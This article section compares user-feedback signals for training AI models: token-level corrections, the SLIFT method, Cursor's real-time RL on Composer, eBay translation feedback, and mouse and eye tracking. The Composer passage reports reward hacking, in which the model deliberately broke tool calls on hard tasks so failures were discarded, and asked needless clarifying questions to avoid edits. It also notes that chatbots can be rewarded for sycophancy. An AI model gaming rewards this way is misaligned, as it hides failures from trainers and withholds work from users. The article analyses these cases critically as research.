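Here $p_i^{\text{with}}$ is the probability of the token at position $i$ when the model has the objection in its context, and $p_i^{\text{without}}$ is the probability when it doesn't. Both also depend on the request and the part of the answer before that token. Suppose "YES" has a probability of 0.9 in both cases, so its $a_i$ is 0, while the probability of the comma after it falls from 0.6 to 0.1 with the objection, so the comma's $a_i$ is −1.8. Training then makes the comma less likely but leaves "YES" alone. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part.

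The method works less well when a message mixes feedback on the last answer with new requests. Suppose a user asks for a packing list under 100 words for a week in Norway in January. The chatbot writes 200 words and leaves out a coat. She replies, "Too long, and where's the coat? Sort it by suitcase. Also, what's the capital of Finland?" A chatbot trained on the whole message might start sorting everyone's packing lists by suitcase.

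Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a method called SLIFT that separates these parts. A frozen copy of the chatbot splits the message into single points and gives each one a label:

- **Fix** means that every good answer to the original request must satisfy the point. The word limit and the coat belong here.
- **Spec** means that the point is compatible with the request but optional, like sorting by suitcase.
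- **Null** means that the point gives no reliable guidance about the original answer, like the question about Finland.

SLIFT then trains two small add-ons to the chatbot. The Generalist learns from the Fix points and changes how the chatbot normally answers. Its training minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_G \,\|\, p_H) + 0.5\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_G \,\|\, p_B)$$

averaged over each position in the logged answers. All three terms are probabilities for the next token. The Generalist's own, $p_G$, depend only on the request and the answer so far. The frozen chatbot gives $p_H$ when it also receives the Fix points, and $p_B$ when it doesn't. The first part of the formula trains the Generalist to behave as if it had already received the corrections, and the second keeps it close to its original behaviour.

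The Specialist learns from the Spec points. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with a short instruction that the Generalist uses to revise its answer once. Null points lead to no change.

Li and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 of the WildChat conversations that Peng and colleagues had collected for WildReward. They tested the models on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, and on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit.

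| Training | IFEval, Qwen3-8B | IFEval, Ministral 14B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 65.9% | 44.5% | 63.8% |
| Token method, whole messages | 79.8% | 63.5% | 41.8% | 60.8% |
| Generalist only | 84.4% | 67.3% | 47.0% | 64.3% |
| Full SLIFT | 86.4% | 69.7% | 47.7% | 66.4% |

Training on whole messages made both models worse, whereas separating the parts improved them. The IFEval results matter most for the argument about judges, because a program that counts words isn't affected by an attractive layout. But IFEval covers only instructions that a program can check, which are a small part of what users complain about.

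Some of the improvement may also come from the extra chance to revise. The full system changed about 13% of Ministral's first drafts on IFEval, and Li and colleagues don't compare it with an untrained model that can also revise its drafts. The Generalist alone, which writes each answer once, improved IFEval scores by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points. Revision can also lower scores. When the researchers removed the examples that teach the Specialist to output KEEP, Ministral's score fell to 57.6%, well below the untrained model's.

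Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with feedback from a simulated user. An LLM annotator checked whether the first reply after each answer was relevant, specific, supported by evidence and possible to act on. It found all four qualities in 97% of the simulated replies and 50% of the real ones. The gap was almost as large after the researchers matched the two sets by task type. A training method that works well with simulated users may therefore work much less well in a live product.

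### Training on programmers' edits

Programmers often show what they think of an answer by what they do with the code. Cursor makes a code editor in which its coding model, Composer, can read files, run commands and change a programmer's code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post from Cursor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains Composer on programmers' reactions.

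Each round of training takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of Composer, records how people respond to it, turns those responses into rewards and updates the model. The company then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no serious decline.

The speed matters because it keeps the feedback relevant to the current model. If Cursor trained on reactions to a version from several months ago, it might correct habits the model no longer had and miss newer ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that old data would also increase the risk of overoptimization. Even fresh data is noisy, and they need large batches of it to make progress.

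Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are small improvements in a product that people use for real work. But the post doesn't report how many people took part, how uncertain the figures are, or whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Users might also have complained less because they waited less. The test also measures much the same reactions that the training rewards, as with GPT-4o's thumbs ratings. Counting the bugs that people later found in the edits would be a more independent check.

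Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards. The first involved tool calls, the fixed-format instructions it writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor initially discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples never lowered Composer's reward. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1, and a discarded example scores 0. If the model has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task, trying scores −0.4 points on average, so the model does better by breaking the tool call and having the example discarded. With these scores, the same holds for every task with a chance of success below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

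The other method was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking and edit. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop and changed the reward.

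Meta had the opposite problem with its AI characters, where the thumbs-up models scored clarifying questions too low because people rarely rate them. Neither reward measured whether a question was useful. A company could test this by taking similar vague requests and comparing what happens when the model asks a question with what happens when it starts work immediately.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed in live use, because real users want to get things done. If the reward captures what users want, they write, raising it must lead to a better model. That is true, but both of Composer's tricks worked because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Cursor caught the excess questions because they caused a visible drop in edits. It would be much harder to notice a gradual increase in code that looks tidy but fails a month later.

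### Star ratings and searches at eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) compared ratings with behaviour on eBay, which translated product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers had rated about 69,000 of the translated titles on a scale of one to five stars.

Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same translations, and their average scores had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave the translation of one bean seed listing one star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.7. The researchers suggest that shoppers may have been reacting to the photograph, the product or the buying experience. However, the experts also agreed poorly with one another, so the lack of correlation was partly because short, jumbled product titles are hard to rate.

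The alternative signal came from searches. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the researchers checked how well its wording matched the original query. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock). The title she clicked contained "bicicleta" but used another word for "lock", so it scored 0.5.

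Training on the star ratings produced no significant improvement, while training on the searches improved both the match with shoppers' queries and a standard measure of translation quality. The search data contained more than twice as many examples, which may explain part of the difference.

This result favours behaviour over ratings, but the signal came from the query as well as the click. The query supplied words that a good translation should contain, as a written correction does, whereas most requests to a chatbot don't include part of the right answer. The score was also easy to exploit, because a title that just repeated the query would match it perfectly, whatever the product was.

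### Mouse and eye movements

A company that wants feedback on every answer could record how people read. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid online workers to ask chatbots about unfamiliar topics while a website tracked their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. The researchers had data from 59 participants after excluding those whose work was poor.

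In 695 cases, participants saw two answers side by side and chose the better one. Reward models given only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also received mouse and eye movement data was right 64% of the time. People tended to spend longer on the answers they preferred and to read further into them. Mouse movements were most informative for long answers, because people had to move the mouse over the text to scroll.

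The researchers then trained eight small language models on preferences from several sources. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training.

| Source of the preferences | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Participants' stated choices | 0.11 |
| Predictions from the text | 0.12 |
| Predictions using eye movements | 0.11 |
| Predictions using mouse movements | 0.35 |
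| Predictions using both | 0.19 |

Mouse movements gave the best results. Adding eye movements made the predictions slightly more accurate but made the trained models worse, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy.

The comparison in the table is unfair to people's stated choices, which appear to be a worse signal than mouse movements. Only the predictions from mouse movements came with a confidence level, which let the researchers give more weight to clear preferences. The prediction model had also learned what the movements meant from those same stated choices, so a company would still need ratings from some users before it could interpret everyone else's mouse movements.

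An LLM judge gave these scores, so they may share the weaknesses that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. Chang and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 30 prompts, and the reviewers favoured the version trained with both kinds of movement over the version before that training. They didn't review the version trained with mouse movements alone, which had the highest score.

Paid participants also behave differently from ordinary users. They had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on each topic. Someone at work might reread a confusing paragraph or leave the mouse on a good answer while making tea, and a program could count either as interest.

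This kind of reward model also needs data on how someone read an answer, so it can't score the many answers generated during reinforcement learning that no user sees. People may object to the tracking, too. Chang and colleagues warn that their work could encourage companies to record mouse or even eye movements without consent.

### What each signal misses

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to write a function that identifies leap years. The table shows what a company might record in four situations:

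| What happens | Rating | Next message | Is the code still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is correct | Probably none | A new request | Yes |
| The code gets 1900 wrong, but nobody notices | Probably none | A new request | Yes |
| The code is correct, but the programmer no longer needs it | Probably none | "Let's drop this feature" | No |
| The code has a mistake, and the programmer repairs it | Probably none | A new request | Partly |

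The first two situations look identical in every column. Users' words and actions don't reveal an error that the user hasn't found, so the company would need to test the code against known dates to find it. In the third situation, the deletion looks like a rejection until the company reads the message that explains it. In the fourth, the programmer's repair is more useful than any rating because it contains the right answer.

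The main advantage of edits is that the company can record what happens to nearly all of them, whatever the programmer's mood. This should reduce the selection bias that affects rating buttons, which people rarely press. Written feedback falls between the two in selection bias. Peng and colleagues found complaints in about 17% of follow-up messages, far more often than Meta AI users give hearts, but this misses people who leave after a bad answer without writing anything.

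Edits to code are also less vulnerable to flattery, because the code has to run. Outside programming, there is often no comparable result to check. Someone who asks for advice about an argument with her sister may thank the chatbot and keep talking because it took her side. Treating those reactions as positive feedback would reward the same sycophancy as a thumbs-up.

Even for programmers, the signal is changing as coding models take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit, but expect them to check in only every few hours in the future. A programmer who comes back to a finished program can run it to see whether it works, which is better evidence than her first impression of a single edit. But her one verdict will cover hundreds of steps, and the company will have to work out which of them made the program succeed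 or fail.
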